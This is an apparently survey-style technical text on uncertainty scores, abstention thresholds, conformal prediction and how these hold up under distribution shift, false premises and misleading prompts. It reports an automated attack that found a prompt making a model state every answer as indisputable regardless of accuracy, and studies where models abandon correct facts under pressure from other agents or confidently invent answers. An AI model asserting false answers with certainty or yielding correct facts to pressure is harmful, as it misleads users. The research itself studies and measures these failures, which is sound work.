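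Combining the hallucination rate with accuracy can penalise a right answer. Artificial Analysis's overall Intelligence Index gives a 10% weight to accuracy on this test and a 5% weight to one minus the hallucination rate. A model with 79 right answers, 12 wrong ones and nine abstentions gets 10.04 points from the two parts. If it replaced one abstention with a right answer, it would get 10.00, because the same 12 errors would make up a larger share of the questions it didn't get right. The net score doesn't penalise right answers in this way.

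### Finding a threshold from labelled questions

The rule $p > L/(1+L)$ needs a probability, but many scores, such as semantic entropy, aren't probabilities. An operator can still apply the rule by measuring how often answers with a given score are right. Suppose the results for 1,000 labelled questions are as follows:

| Semantic entropy | Questions | Right | Points if answered, $L=1$ | Points if answered, $L=3$ |
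|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 88% | +304 | +208 |
| Above 0, up to 0.6 | 200 | 70% | +80 | −40 |
| Above 0.6, up to 1.2 | 200 | 55% | +20 | −160 |
| Above 1.2 | 200 | 29% | −84 | −368 |

With $L=1$, the system should answer when the entropy is 1.2 or less, and with $L=3$, only when the entropy is zero. With $L=9$, it should never answer, because even unanimous answers are right less than 90% of the time.

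The choice of threshold should depend on the accuracy of the answers nearest to it. With $L=3$, the required accuracy is 75%. Answers with an entropy of up to 0.6 are right 82% of the time overall, but only because the unanimous answers raise the average, and adding the second row loses 40 points.

An operator can use narrower bands or fit a curve that converts scores into probabilities. Either way, the threshold that did best on the labelled questions probably did so partly by luck, so a fair estimate of its performance requires a separate set of questions.

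### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction chooses a threshold with a guaranteed limit on errors. It works with any score, and the following version covers both single answers and longer texts containing several claims.

1. The operator sets aside $n$ labelled questions that played no part in building the score, and has the model answer them.
2. For each answer, the operator records $r$, the highest confidence of any false claim in it. If the answer contains no false claims, $r$ is 0. For an answer that states a single fact, $r$ is its confidence if it is wrong and 0 if it is right.
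3. The operator chooses a tolerated error rate $\alpha$, sorts the $n$ values and takes the $k$-th smallest as the threshold $q$, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$.
4. For a new question, the system shows only the claims with a confidence above $q$. If none are left, it abstains.

The chance that the system shows anything false is then at most $\alpha$.

Suppose a model gives single-fact answers to 99 questions and gets 70 right. With $\alpha = 0.10$, $k$ is 90. The 70 right answers have value 0, so $q$ is the confidence of the 20th least confident wrong answer, say 0.82. The other nine wrong answers have higher confidence.

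The same guarantee holds for a useless confidence score, but the model abstains much more often. If confidence were random, a threshold that let through nine of the 29 wrong answers would let through only about 22 of the 70 right ones, whereas with a good score it might let through 60.

For longer texts, the procedure removes individual claims instead of whole answers. Suppose a biography has five claims with confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.40, and the third and fifth are false. Its $r$ is 0.70 when it is used as a labelled example. If it were a new text and the threshold were 0.82, it would keep its first two claims and lose the true claim at 0.60. Longer texts have more chances to include a confident false claim, which tends to raise the threshold and remove more true claims.

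The guarantee limits errors as a share of all questions, including those on which the system abstains. If 41 of the 70 right answers are above the threshold, the system shows 50 answers, and nine of them, or 18%, are wrong. Users see only those 50 answers, so they may care more about this error rate.

A related method, Learn-then-Test, limits the error rate among the answers shown. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) use half of their labelled data to fit a score and propose thresholds, then test the thresholds on the other half, starting with the strictest. A threshold passes if they can be 90% confident that its error rate is below the target. They stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed, or abstain on every question if none did. They can end up with a threshold that misses the target only if the first such threshold they test passes, which has at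 most a 10% chance of happening.

Under this confidence requirement, if the target error rate is 10% and 200 test answers pass a threshold, at most 14 of them (7%) can be wrong. A system certified this way will therefore usually abstain more often than one whose operator picks the threshold with a measured error rate of 10%.

### Why the guarantee depends on exchangeability

Random quantities are exchangeable if all their possible orders are equally probable. Questions drawn independently from one source are exchangeable. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are also exchangeable, although they aren't independent, because each card dealt changes what is left.

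Conformal prediction uses this assumption in a single step. If the $n$ labelled values and the new value $r_{n+1}$ are exchangeable, the new value is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places when all of them are sorted. Therefore

$$P(r_{n+1} \le q) \ge \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha$$

In the example with 99 labelled questions, the system shows a wrong answer only if the new value lands in one of the top ten of 100 places. (The tied zeros don't weaken the guarantee.)

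Now suppose the labelled questions were general trivia but users ask about drug interactions, and the model answers 25% of the users' questions wrongly with a confidence above 0.82. The new value then lands in the top ten places 25% of the time instead of 10%. The threshold stays at 0.82 because the operator calculated it from trivia alone, and labelling more trivia questions wouldn't help. Updating the model can also violate the assumption, even if the questions stay the same, because the labelled values came from the old model.

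The guarantee also applies only to the average over all questions, so even without distribution shift, a system with a 10% limit could give wrong answers to 2% of history questions and 30% of chemistry questions if chemistry questions were rare enough.

### Weakening the assumption

The simplest protection is to allow for a shift of limited size. If up to 5% of questions might come from an unknown source, in the worst case the system answers all of them incorrectly. To keep the total error rate at 10%, the operator must set $\alpha$ to about 5.3% for the familiar questions. This roughly halves the errors the threshold can let through, but it also makes the system withhold some correct answers.

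Weighting can handle a known change in the mix of questions. If medical questions have become 20 times as common relative to the others, each labelled medical question counts 20 times. The new question also gets a weight, and the method has to treat its unknown value as above every threshold. Suppose only two of 99 labelled questions are medical. A new medical question then has 20/(97 + 40 + 20), or 12.7%, of the total weight. This exceeds the 10% allowed for errors, so the system has to abstain on every medical question. With 20 labelled medical questions, the new question's share would be 4%, and the system could answer some medical questions.

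Weighting also assumes that the model is as reliable on medical questions as it was before and the operator knows how the mix has changed. Saeed and colleagues describe a recent method, DS-CP, which gives more weight to labelled examples that resemble the new ones. They classify its guarantee under shift as partial.

Their own system keeps a separate threshold for each known kind of input and uses the model's hidden states to match a new input to the most similar kind. If the input resembles none of them, or if a monitor detects a change in the stream of inputs, the system uses the stricter of two certified thresholds, so a detected shift can only make it abstain more.

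The tests used three models with 0.6 to about 4 billion parameters on tasks with a fixed list of options, such as sorting news stories or answering multiple-choice questions. The target error rate was 10%. Under shift, the error rate exceeded this target in 3 to 5 of 27 tests with a score trained on several signs of uncertainty, and in 5 to 15 with the probability of the top option, certified in the same way. If exchangeability had held, the expected number of failures would have been at most about three, so the trained score came close to what the guarantee would have allowed.

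Choosing thresholds by similarity contributed little to this result. The quality of the score and the choice of labelled data mattered more. That data included two tasks chosen to imitate a shift. A third method answered only when a conformal set of plausible options contained a single option, and it exceeded the target in 9 to 14 tests. Such sets guarantee that the right option is usually included, but they don't guarantee a low error rate among the questions answered.

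Saeed and colleagues state that no guarantee is possible for shifts the system hasn't encountered. New labelled examples can restore the guarantee for a particular kind of question, but they take time to collect. For a target error rate of 10% and 90% confidence, a threshold needs at least 22 test answers with no errors, or at least 38 with one error.

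## How scores and thresholds hold up when the questions change

An uncertainty score can fail on new questions in two ways. It may stop ranking wrong answers as more uncertain than right ones, or it may rank them as well as before but on a different scale, so that the old threshold no longer works.

Suppose a model answers ten trivia questions. Its right answers have uncertainty scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, and its wrong answers have 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.4. An operator who wants to catch 80% of the errors sets the threshold at 0.65.

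On one new set of ten questions, the answers are longer and every score is 0.5 higher. On another, the ten scores are the same as the original ones, but the right answers now have scores of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.1, and the wrong answers have the other five.

| Questions | AUROC | Errors caught at 0.65 | Right answers withheld at 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trivia | 0.96 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
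| Every score 0.5 higher | 0.96 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Same scores, different order | 0.48 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Raising the threshold to 1.15 fixes the second case, and the operator needs only some labelled questions from the new source to find that value. No threshold fixes the third case, where catching four of the five errors would also withhold four of the five right answers.

*Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) is an early demonstration that selective answering falls short of its expected precision in a new domain, as Du, Nguyen and colleagues note in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026).

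### Thresholds set on one dataset and used on another

Bakman and colleagues measured how well thresholds transfer for all 19 of their estimators. They set each threshold on 500 labelled questions, applied it to 1,000 test questions, and averaged the results over five runs. The target was a recall $r^*$, the share of wrong answers that the threshold should catch. If it actually catches a share $r$, it misses the target by $|r^* - r|$. Average recall error is the mean over a set $\mathcal{R}$ of targets, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001:

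$$\mathrm{ARE} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{r^* \in \mathcal{R}} |r^* - r|$$

In the second case above, the target was 0.8 and the threshold caught every error, so recall was 0.2 above the target. A threshold that flagged every answer, whatever the target, would have an average recall error of 0.5, the worst possible value.

These are the errors for Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, with thresholds from TriviaQA itself, from Natural Questions and from the GSM8K mathematical problems:

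| Score | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
| MARS | 0.035 | 0.025 | 0.077 |
| Eccentricity | 0.040 | 0.037 | 0.069 |
| Eccentricity-C | 0.040 | 0.039 | 0.098 |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.030 | 0.093 | 0.103 |
| Degree | 0.041 | 0.033 | 0.169 |
| P(True) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 |

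The test answers and their scores don't depend on where the threshold came from, so the ranking of the answers is the same in all three columns. The error therefore grows from left to right only because the scale of the scores differs between question sets. With thresholds from TriviaQA, P(True) met its targets as closely as semantic entropy did, but with thresholds from mathematics it missed them by an average of 25.5 percentage points.

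Verbalized confidence missed its targets by 17 points even without a shift, probably because the stated numbers cluster on a few values. If 60% of the wrong answers come with the same stated confidence, moving the threshold past that number changes recall by 60 points, so no threshold can reach the targets in between.

Bakman and colleagues name MARS, semantic entropy and eccentricity as the only scores whose error stayed at or below 0.10 in every setting. By their figures, Eccentricity-C, which scores each answer separately, also met this limit. The other 15 scores all exceeded 0.10 for Llama when the thresholds came from GSM8K. For GPT-4o-mini, only seven of 16 scores did, so how well a threshold transfers also depends on the model.

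LARS, a small network that scores an answer from its tokens and their probabilities, was trained on examples from all three datasets, but this didn't put its scores on a common scale. When thresholds from TriviaQA were used on GSM8K, its error for GPT-4o-mini was 0.395, the highest in the study.

A low average recall error doesn't make a score useful. A random number between 0 and 1 would have an error close to zero, because any threshold on it flags the same share of answers in every dataset. The metric also doesn't count how many right answers the system withholds or show whether the threshold caught too many errors or too few. An operator should therefore check it together with AUROC or PRR.

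### Repairing the scale

Recalibration, which uses graded answers to convert scores into probabilities, can help even when those answers come from other questions. In *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026), a method called TAC reduced calibration error by an average of 13.9 points in such tests. It barely changed how the scores ranked answers, raising AUROC by only 0.24 points. TAC transferred fairly well between TriviaQA and SciQ's science questions, but less well to or from PopQA, probably because PopQA asks about rarer entities.

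Recalibration can also make confidence estimates worse. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested a calibrator built on token probabilities that worked well on familiar questions. When moved from one set of mathematical problems to another, the calibrator produced worse probabilities than the raw token probabilities, probably because the relationship between token probability and agreement among answers had changed.

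Some thresholds still work on a different dataset. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) set thresholds on LongFact, a collection of questions that need long factual answers, and applied them to the biographies in FactScore. Error rates stayed broadly in line with their targets, especially the stricter ones. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) found that thresholds did much worse when moved from one score to another than when moved between datasets.

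A threshold can fail when the mix of questions changes, even if every question is of a familiar kind. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, set one threshold for a mixture of multiple-choice questions and then changed the proportions of the groups in it. The error rate within a group exceeded its limit in up to 47% of trials. With separate thresholds by topic and difficulty, this never happened in 500 trials for two models on a science exam, but the share of questions the models answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points.

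### The same question in a different prompt

Real questions come with typos, earlier conversation and developer instructions. Bakman and colleagues varied each of these without changing the right answer, then measured PRR, so their tests show how well the scores still rank answers, not whether a threshold still works.

Adding three earlier questions and answers as chat history before each test question made little difference to any score except one based on attention weights. The earlier questions were either of the same type as the test question or from the other dataset. With GPT-4o-mini on mathematics, earlier questions of the same type improved the probability-based scores, perhaps because they served as worked examples. Most scores also worked nearly as well when a question contained two typos, each made by replacing, swapping, deleting or inserting a random character.

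An instruction to answer with conviction hurt the scores much more. Bakman and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B wording that a developer might plausibly write. For GPT-4o-mini, they ran a 15-round automated search for the wording that hurt three chosen scores most, so those results reflect a deliberate attack rather than ordinary use. The winning prompt required the model to present every answer as indisputable, whether or not it was accurate.

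This attack damaged probability-based scores most, and it did less damage to scores based on agreement among samples. The design of the search doesn't explain the difference, since two of the three scores it targeted were based on agreement. A confident tone may raise the token probabilities of a wrong answer without making the model give the same wrong answer every time.

### Averaging several scores

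If different scores fail on different questions, combining them might help. Bakman and colleagues used 100 sample questions to put the scores on a common scale, by subtracting each score's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, and then took a plain average. This step needs no correct answers. The alternative was a linear model trained on the same 100 questions with their answers, after recalibrating each score. The resulting PRR was:

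| Method | TriviaQA, Llama-3-8B | TriviaQA, GPT-4o-mini | GSM8K, Llama-3-8B | GSM8K, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single score | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Average of raw scores | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Average of normalised scores | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Linear model on recalibrated scores | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

The normalised average matched or beat the best single score on trivia but fell short of it on mathematics. Even a tie is useful, because an operator doesn't know in advance which single score will be best. Without the two trained scores, LARS and SAPLMA, averaging helped more on trivia, raising PRR from 0.68 to 0.74 for Llama and from 0.74 to 0.82 for GPT-4o-mini.

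Computing every score takes a lot of sampling, though, and the experiment didn't test averaged scores when the questions changed. The means and standard deviations come from sample questions, so they can go out of date, as a threshold can.

### Invented entities and the choice of grader

ALCUNA is a dataset of questions about artificial entities, which were created by altering the attributes of real ones, so no model can have learned about them in training. Wang, Moktar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in LLMs*, compared 12 scores for Llama-2-7B-chat on ALCUNA and on two reading-comprehension sets that they treated as in-distribution. They conclude in the abstract that density-based methods and P(True) are superior out of distribution.

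That conclusion relies on grades from Gemma 7B, one of five graders in the study. Students also graded 600 of the ALCUNA answers by hand, and the PRR figures look very different under their grades:

| Score | ROUGE-L | Gemma 7B | Vicuna 7B | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | 0.73 | −0.13 | −0.16 | 0.71 |
| Perplexity | 0.12 | −0.10 | −0.65 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.31 | −0.50 | 0.65 |
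| Robust density estimation | −0.12 | −0.09 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Mahalanobis distance | −0.24 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| P(True) | 0.11 | −0.03 | −0.75 | 0.33 |

Under human grading, the two density methods and P(True) did worse than every other score except one that compares the wording of sampled answers. Mean token entropy did best (0.711), followed by perplexity (0.658). Even under Gemma's grades, P(True) was slightly worse than discarding answers at random. It looked better on ALCUNA only because many other scores fell below it.

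Wang and colleagues chose Gemma because its grades seemed close to human ones, but on this dataset the scores rank in almost opposite orders under the two graders. The treatment of abstention may be one cause. The prompt allowed Llama to reply "I don't know", and the study counted this as the best possible answer. But the study instructed the grading models to judge only how closely an answer matched the reference, so a grader that followed the instructions literally would mark an abstention as wrong.

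This study is therefore poor evidence for density methods or P(True) under shift. The human grades favour token probabilities, but they cover one dataset and one model from 2023. Llama also couldn't know any of the answers, so a high PRR here probably means that the score separated abstentions and lucky guesses from invented answers. That may be why mean token entropy did far better under human grading on ALCUNA than on CoQA's conversational questions, where its PRR was 0.17.

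### Questions with a false premise

"Why did Einstein win the Nobel Prize for relativity?" has no right answer, because he won it for the photoelectric effect. A good reply corrects the premise. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) tested whether scores can detect such questions, using five open-weight models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. The test used real questions from a Reddit forum, taken from the CREPE dataset: 500 with a false premise and 500 without one.

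| Signal | AUROC for detecting a false premise |
|---|---|
| Confidence from token probabilities | 0.49–0.58 |
| P(True) | 0.54–0.58 |
| P(IK), asked in words | 0.54–0.66 |
| Asking directly whether the premise is sound | 0.43–0.67 |
| Words in the question alone | 0.59 |
| Classifier on hidden states | 0.69–0.73 |
| Difference between average hidden states | 0.74–0.78 |

The models answered questions with false premises about as confidently as sound ones, and larger models were not clearly better. The hidden states contained some information about the premise beyond what the wording revealed, but an AUROC below 0.8 would still leave many false premises undetected.

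Results look far better on another dataset, SelfAware, where classifiers on hidden states reached 0.97 to 0.99. But the unanswerable questions in SelfAware are often philosophical and use different vocabulary from the answerable ones, so a classifier that saw only the words of the question reached 0.87. The hidden-state classifiers scored between 0.65 and 0.70 when trained on SelfAware and tested on CREPE.

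Telling a model to check premises didn't solve the problem either, because the model challenged sound premises as well as false ones, with a false-challenge rate of 57%. Giving the same instruction only when the hidden-state classifier flagged a question tripled the precision of the challenges.

Token probabilities do identify some impossible questions. When Wagner asked Gemma 2 2B about countries with made-up names, the model's confidence separated these questions from ones about real countries with an AUROC of 0.90. The model was less confident when it had never seen the name, but a question with a false premise about a familiar subject has no unfamiliar name to lower its confidence.

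Fake names that resemble real ones seem to fall in between. Zhang, Yang and Zhou (2026), in *Robust Uncertainty Quantification for Factual Generation of Large Language Models*, asked four models for biographies of 77 people who don't exist, with names such as "Albert Einstan". Predictive entropy detected the false biographies with an AUROC of 0.54 for Llama 3 8B and 0.75 for Mistral 7B. Splitting each biography into facts and averaging a probability-based score over them gave AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.86.

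The paper's own method scored between 0.76 and 0.90 on individual facts. It looks the person up in Wikidata, a public database, and reverses the scale for biographies it labels as invented, so that high probability counts as high uncertainty. Much of the improvement may come from the lookup.

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audited a language model that people already use on their own devices. The model invented answers to 69.1% of 110 questions with false premises, 43 percentage points more than a comparable Gemma model. It refused only 0.7% of 150 ordinary questions. On factual questions in general, its confidence stayed near 100% almost regardless of its accuracy, so no confidence threshold would have filtered out many of the errors.

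### Facts later than the training data

A question about an event after the end of the training data resembles a question about an invented country, since the model has no answer to recall and may be uncertain. Errors are harder to detect when the answer to a question has changed since training. If a minister leaves office, a model that named that person yesterday gives the same answer today, which is now wrong. Its token probabilities and hidden states are also the same, so no score computed from the model alone can detect the change.

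A model's knowledge doesn't end at a single date, which complicates sending every question about recent events to a search engine. *LLMLagBench* (2025) tested models on dated events and found several partial cutoffs within one model, because different phases of training had added knowledge up to different times. The cutoffs that providers declare, and those that models give when asked, could differ from the measured ones by months or years.

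Smaller models were also less likely to refuse questions about events after their cutoff, so they were more prone to invent an answer. This evidence is indirect because the benchmark counted refusals, not uncertainty scores, and a model can be uncertain and still answer.

### Questions in other languages

A change of language can cause both failures at once. Du and colleagues tested 25 models that assign a probability to each of a fixed list of options, using matched questions in 14 languages. For each model, they set the threshold that gave 95% accuracy among the accepted answers in English, then applied it to the other languages. Accuracy among the accepted answers averaged 92.6% in those languages. In Tamil it averaged 90.0%, so the error rate was twice the intended 5%.

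Confidence fell by only about half as much as accuracy, 1.8 points compared with 3.5, so the same confidence score no longer corresponded to the same accuracy. The scores also became worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. AUROC fell from 0.889 in English to an average of 0.867 in the other languages, and from 0.895 to 0.853 on the questions matched with Tamil.

New thresholds fixed the first problem and required few labelled questions. Accuracy on accepted answers rose to 93.7% with 50 labelled questions per language and to 94.7% with 200. But because the ranking was worse, restoring the full 95% meant accepting fewer answers. The share of answers accepted was 85% in English, but averaged only 73% in the other languages and was 60% in Tamil.

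Losses also depended on the underlying model. All eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost 13.6 to 17.8 points of accuracy in Tamil, while the other 17 lost 2.9 to 5.7. The average drop in Tamil was largest, at 20 points, on tests of general knowledge, the category closest to factual question answering.

An earlier multiple-choice comparison, *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), found the same pattern in ranking. Llama 3's AUROC was 0.67 in languages with plenty of training text and 0.61 in languages with little.

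On open-ended questions, the effect depends heavily on the score. *Shared Doubt* reports these AUROC figures for Qwen3 8B on the multilingual set MKQA:

| Score | Spanish | Russian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised probability | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Stated confidence | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| P(True) | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Probe trained on French answers | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

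Length-normalised probability ranked answers about equally well in all three languages but was badly calibrated in each. P(True) had a much lower calibration error, between 0.12 and 0.19, but this was because the model got only 12% to 18% of these questions right. A P(True) close to zero for every answer would produce almost exactly those errors. In Spanish, P(True) ranked wrong answers above right ones more often than not.

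The probe tended to rank answers less well in languages more distant from French. Its calibration depended instead on whether the model's accuracy in the new language was close to its accuracy in French. A probe could therefore rank answers well in a closely related language and still need new labelled questions to correct its probabilities.

Even these comparisons can look too favourable if a language model translated the test questions. Du and colleagues tested models on human and machine translations of the same items, and the models did better on the machine translations in all 23 pairings of test and language. On XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy was 91.2% in English, 87.1% on machine translations and 81.2% on human translations.

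## Uncertainty as a measure of how firmly a model holds a fact

A model can answer two questions correctly but be more easily led to change one answer than the other. One answer may stay the same when the question is reworded, when the output is sampled randomly and when the prompt includes a misleading remark, while any of these is enough to change the other. Accuracy does not measure this difference, because both original answers are correct.

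Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give a clear example in *Illusions of Confidence?*. They used two methods to teach Qwen2.5-32B 100 facts that it had previously got wrong. The first trained the model on paraphrases of each question and its answer. The second did the same, but also trained the model to give the same answer whatever text came before the question. Accuracy afterwards was almost the same, at 92.4% and 93.0%. But when the prompt also contained misleading material from other AI agents or from documents, accuracy was 30.9% with the first method and 60.6% with the second.

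An uncertainty score might reveal how firmly a model holds a fact without the need for misleading prompts. Such a prompt seems more likely to change a correct answer with a probability of 0.55 than one with a probability of 0.99.

### The Factual Robustness Score

The Factual Robustness Score (FRS), proposed by Fastowski and colleagues, combines a model's uncertainty about a fact with how well its correct answer withstands higher sampling temperatures. The score builds on their temperature test, which takes facts that a model gets right at temperature 0 and samples ten answers at each temperature from 0.2 to 2.0, in steps of 0.2. They tested each model on 1,000 such facts from each of three datasets and limited answers to five tokens.

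The score uses two measurements for each fact. The first is the entropy over the ten most probable tokens at each position in the original answer, averaged over the answer. This average, $H$, is calculated with base-10 logarithms and ranges from 0 (certain) to 1 (ten equally probable tokens). The second is the breaking temperature $t$, the first temperature at which fewer than half of the ten sampled answers contain the reference answer.

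The score is then

$$f = (1-H)^d\,(t+1) - \frac{H}{t+1}, \qquad \mathrm{FRS} = \frac{f+1}{f+2}$$

The first term of $f$ rewards certainty and a high breaking temperature, and the second subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. The exponent $d$ controls how heavily uncertainty counts. With $d=1$, a fact with $H=0.1$ that breaks at $t=1.0$ has

$$f = 0.9 \times 2 - \frac{0.1}{2} = 1.75, \qquad \mathrm{FRS} = \frac{2.75}{3.75} = 0.73$$

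The same fact would score 0.67 if it broke at 0.2 and 0.79 if it broke at 2.0. Even a fact with zero entropy scores only 0.80 if it breaks at 2.0. Facts that never break in the test score 1, so no fact can score between 0.80 and 1.

Because of this gap, we can calculate from a model's average score the minimum share of its facts that survived every temperature. If a share $s$ survived and all the others scored their maximum of 0.80, the average would be $0.8 + 0.2s$. An average of 0.935 therefore requires $s$ to be at least 0.675.

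| Model | Average FRS ($d=1$) | Average FRS ($d=50$) | Smallest possible share that never broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.761 | 0.587 | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.812 | 0.663 | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.855 | 0.740 | 28% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.923 | 0.875 | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.935 | 0.878 | 68% |

The stricter version with $d=50$ narrows the estimate because it scores most broken facts near 0.5 and unbroken ones at 1. Qwen2.5-14B's average of 0.878 therefore suggests that roughly three quarters of its facts never broke. For the two best models, the average mainly reflects how many facts never broke during the test and gives little information about when the others did.

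Larger models scored higher within each family, but Qwen2.5-3B scored higher than the larger Llama-3.1-8B. These comparisons aren't quite fair, because each model was tested on questions it had answered correctly, so a model that knows less may have been tested on easier facts.

### What makes a fact break

In the experiment, more uncertain answers tended to break at lower temperatures, but entropy did not predict the breaking temperature well enough to make raising the temperature unnecessary. The correlation between the two averaged −0.48, which means that entropy accounts for about 23% of the variation in breaking temperature. For GPT-4o-mini, the correlation was only −0.24. Fastowski and colleagues conclude that the two measure different aspects of robustness and that a score should include both.

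For a one-token answer, though, the breaking temperature adds no new evidence about the model. Temperature only rescales the token probabilities, so anyone who has them all can calculate where the answer will break, apart from sampling noise. The calculation also shows why entropy is a poor guide. Suppose the right token has a probability of 0.9 and a single rival has the other 0.1. The right token stays above 50% at every temperature, because raising the temperature can only bring the two closer to equal. If 1,000 unrelated tokens share the 0.1 equally instead, the right token falls to 40% at a temperature of 1.4 and to 9% at 2.0.

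The answer with one rival has higher entropy over the top ten tokens (0.14, compared with less than 0.05), yet it never breaks. A breaking temperature can therefore depend heavily on the total probability of thousands of irrelevant tokens. A user has more reason to worry about a single plausible rival, such as Sydney for Canberra, and this test may miss it.

Ten samples also give a noisy estimate of when accuracy falls below half. If a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, there is a 17% chance that fewer than five of ten samples will be correct. If its true accuracy stayed at 60% over five successive temperatures, the test would record the answer as broken about 60% of the time.

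Models seemed to hold some kinds of fact more firmly than others. Fastowski and colleagues took the 1,000 highest-scoring and 1,000 lowest-scoring facts for each model and sorted them by type of question. Up to 72.9% of the questions with numerical answers were in the high-scoring group, as were up to 64.9% of those about places. The share was lowest for questions about people's names.

Fastowski and colleagues suggest that length explains this, since a year often takes fewer tokens than a name and leaves fewer chances for error. If the model has an 80% chance of choosing each token correctly at some temperature, it gets a one-token year right 80% of the time and a four-token name only 41% of the time, even though it is equally sure of each token. The high-scoring groups are also partly arbitrary for the two best models. Each model had 3,000 facts, and at least 2,000 of Qwen2.5-14B's and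 1,800 of GPT-4o-mini's tied at 1, so the score can't determine which 1,000 belong in the group.

Raising the temperature to as high as 1 often lowers accuracy only slightly. In *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026), raising it from almost 0 to 1 lowered accuracy on TriviaQA from 45% to 40% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 58% to 53% for Qwen3-8B. Accuracy fell more on MedMCQA, a set of medical multiple-choice questions, from 50% to 18% for Llama and from 39% to 12% for Qwen. Since guessing would score about 25%, the models probably often failed to name a valid option, which is a different problem from failing to recall a fact.

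*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) found that temperature had almost no effect in four newer models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma-4-31B. On 1,094 questions about little-known subjects, the share of complete answers differed by at most 0.46 percentage points between temperatures 0 and 1. The average could stay the same even if a model lost some facts and gained others. But if newer models lose few facts below a temperature of 1, the FRS would distinguish their facts mainly by what happens at higher temperatures, which few people use.

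### Does resistance to temperature carry over to changed prompts?

People who use a model are more likely to change the prompt than to raise the temperature to 2.0. Fastowski and colleagues didn't test whether models also still answer correctly on facts with a high FRS when the prompt changes, and the related studies use other measures of certainty.

Two papers found that token probability has some value in predicting how stable a model's answers are. In *ProSA* (2024), models answering questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, were less sensitive to the wording of the prompt when they gave their chosen option a higher probability. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo to reconsider their answers to reasoning problems. Both models kept an answer more often when its token probability was high, but a simple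 request to think again could still easily make them abandon answers with a probability of around 0.9.

In a harsher test, Xu and colleagues collected 995 factual questions that Qwen3-30B answered correctly in all 30 samples at a temperature of 0.7. They then preceded each question with a conversation in which other AI agents all gave the same plausible wrong answer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. For example, the model had always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but it switched to Jacob Palis after the other agents gave that answer.

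All 995 facts had perfect agreement among samples, so agreement could not identify the third that would survive. The FRS might still do so, because answers that agree at a temperature of 0.7 can differ in entropy and break at different higher temperatures. Measuring each fact's breaking temperature and comparing it with the outcome would test this.

To find a better predictor, Xu and colleagues asked the model related questions about the correct answer, such as the person's profession. Their neighbour-consistency score is

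$$S = \hat p_0 \prod_{i=1}^{m} \hat p_i^{\,1/m}$$

where $\hat p_0$ is the share of samples that answer the original question correctly and $\hat p_i$ is the share for related question $i$. If the model always gets the original question right but gets two related ones right 90% and 40% of the time, the score is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.4} = 0.60$.

Researchers compared the top and bottom 35% of facts by a score of the model's related knowledge, using only facts that the model had answered correctly in every sample. Across four models, misleading messages from other agents lowered accuracy by 11% to 19% in the top group and by 23% to 29% in the bottom group. Related knowledge therefore predicts resistance to such messages among facts that appear equally certain from sampling. The score is far from a perfect predictor, and computing it requires about eight related questions with known answers for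 each fact.

The size of the losses depends on the test. In a later experiment with unanimous wrong answers, the same Qwen3 model was still 62% accurate in the bottom group and 81% accurate in the top group, compared with 33.8% in the first experiment. The prompts or the choice of questions must have made a large difference.

Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, also found that models could easily abandon facts they knew in two wordings. After up to four messages insisting on a wrong answer, eight small models adopted it in 51.7% to 95.9% of cases. In a separate test of three models with one message per question, twelve alternative wordings of the message led to adoption rates that were on average 13 to 29 percentage points lower than with a standard contradiction, depending on the model.

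A model can give up an answer without losing the fact. Llama-3.2-3B adopted the wrong answer to 300 questions. When asked again, it answered 24 correctly in the same conversation and 267 in a fresh one. Its weights were the same in both cases, so the test measured its tendency to contradict the user at least as much as its memory.

### Common and rare entities

The facts that held up best in the experiments by Xu and colleagues also tended to be better known. Their median popularity, as rated by a language model, was about 7 out of 10, compared with 4 for the low-scoring group. Well-known facts appear more often in training data, which might make models hold them more firmly. But questions about obscure subjects can also be harder in other ways.

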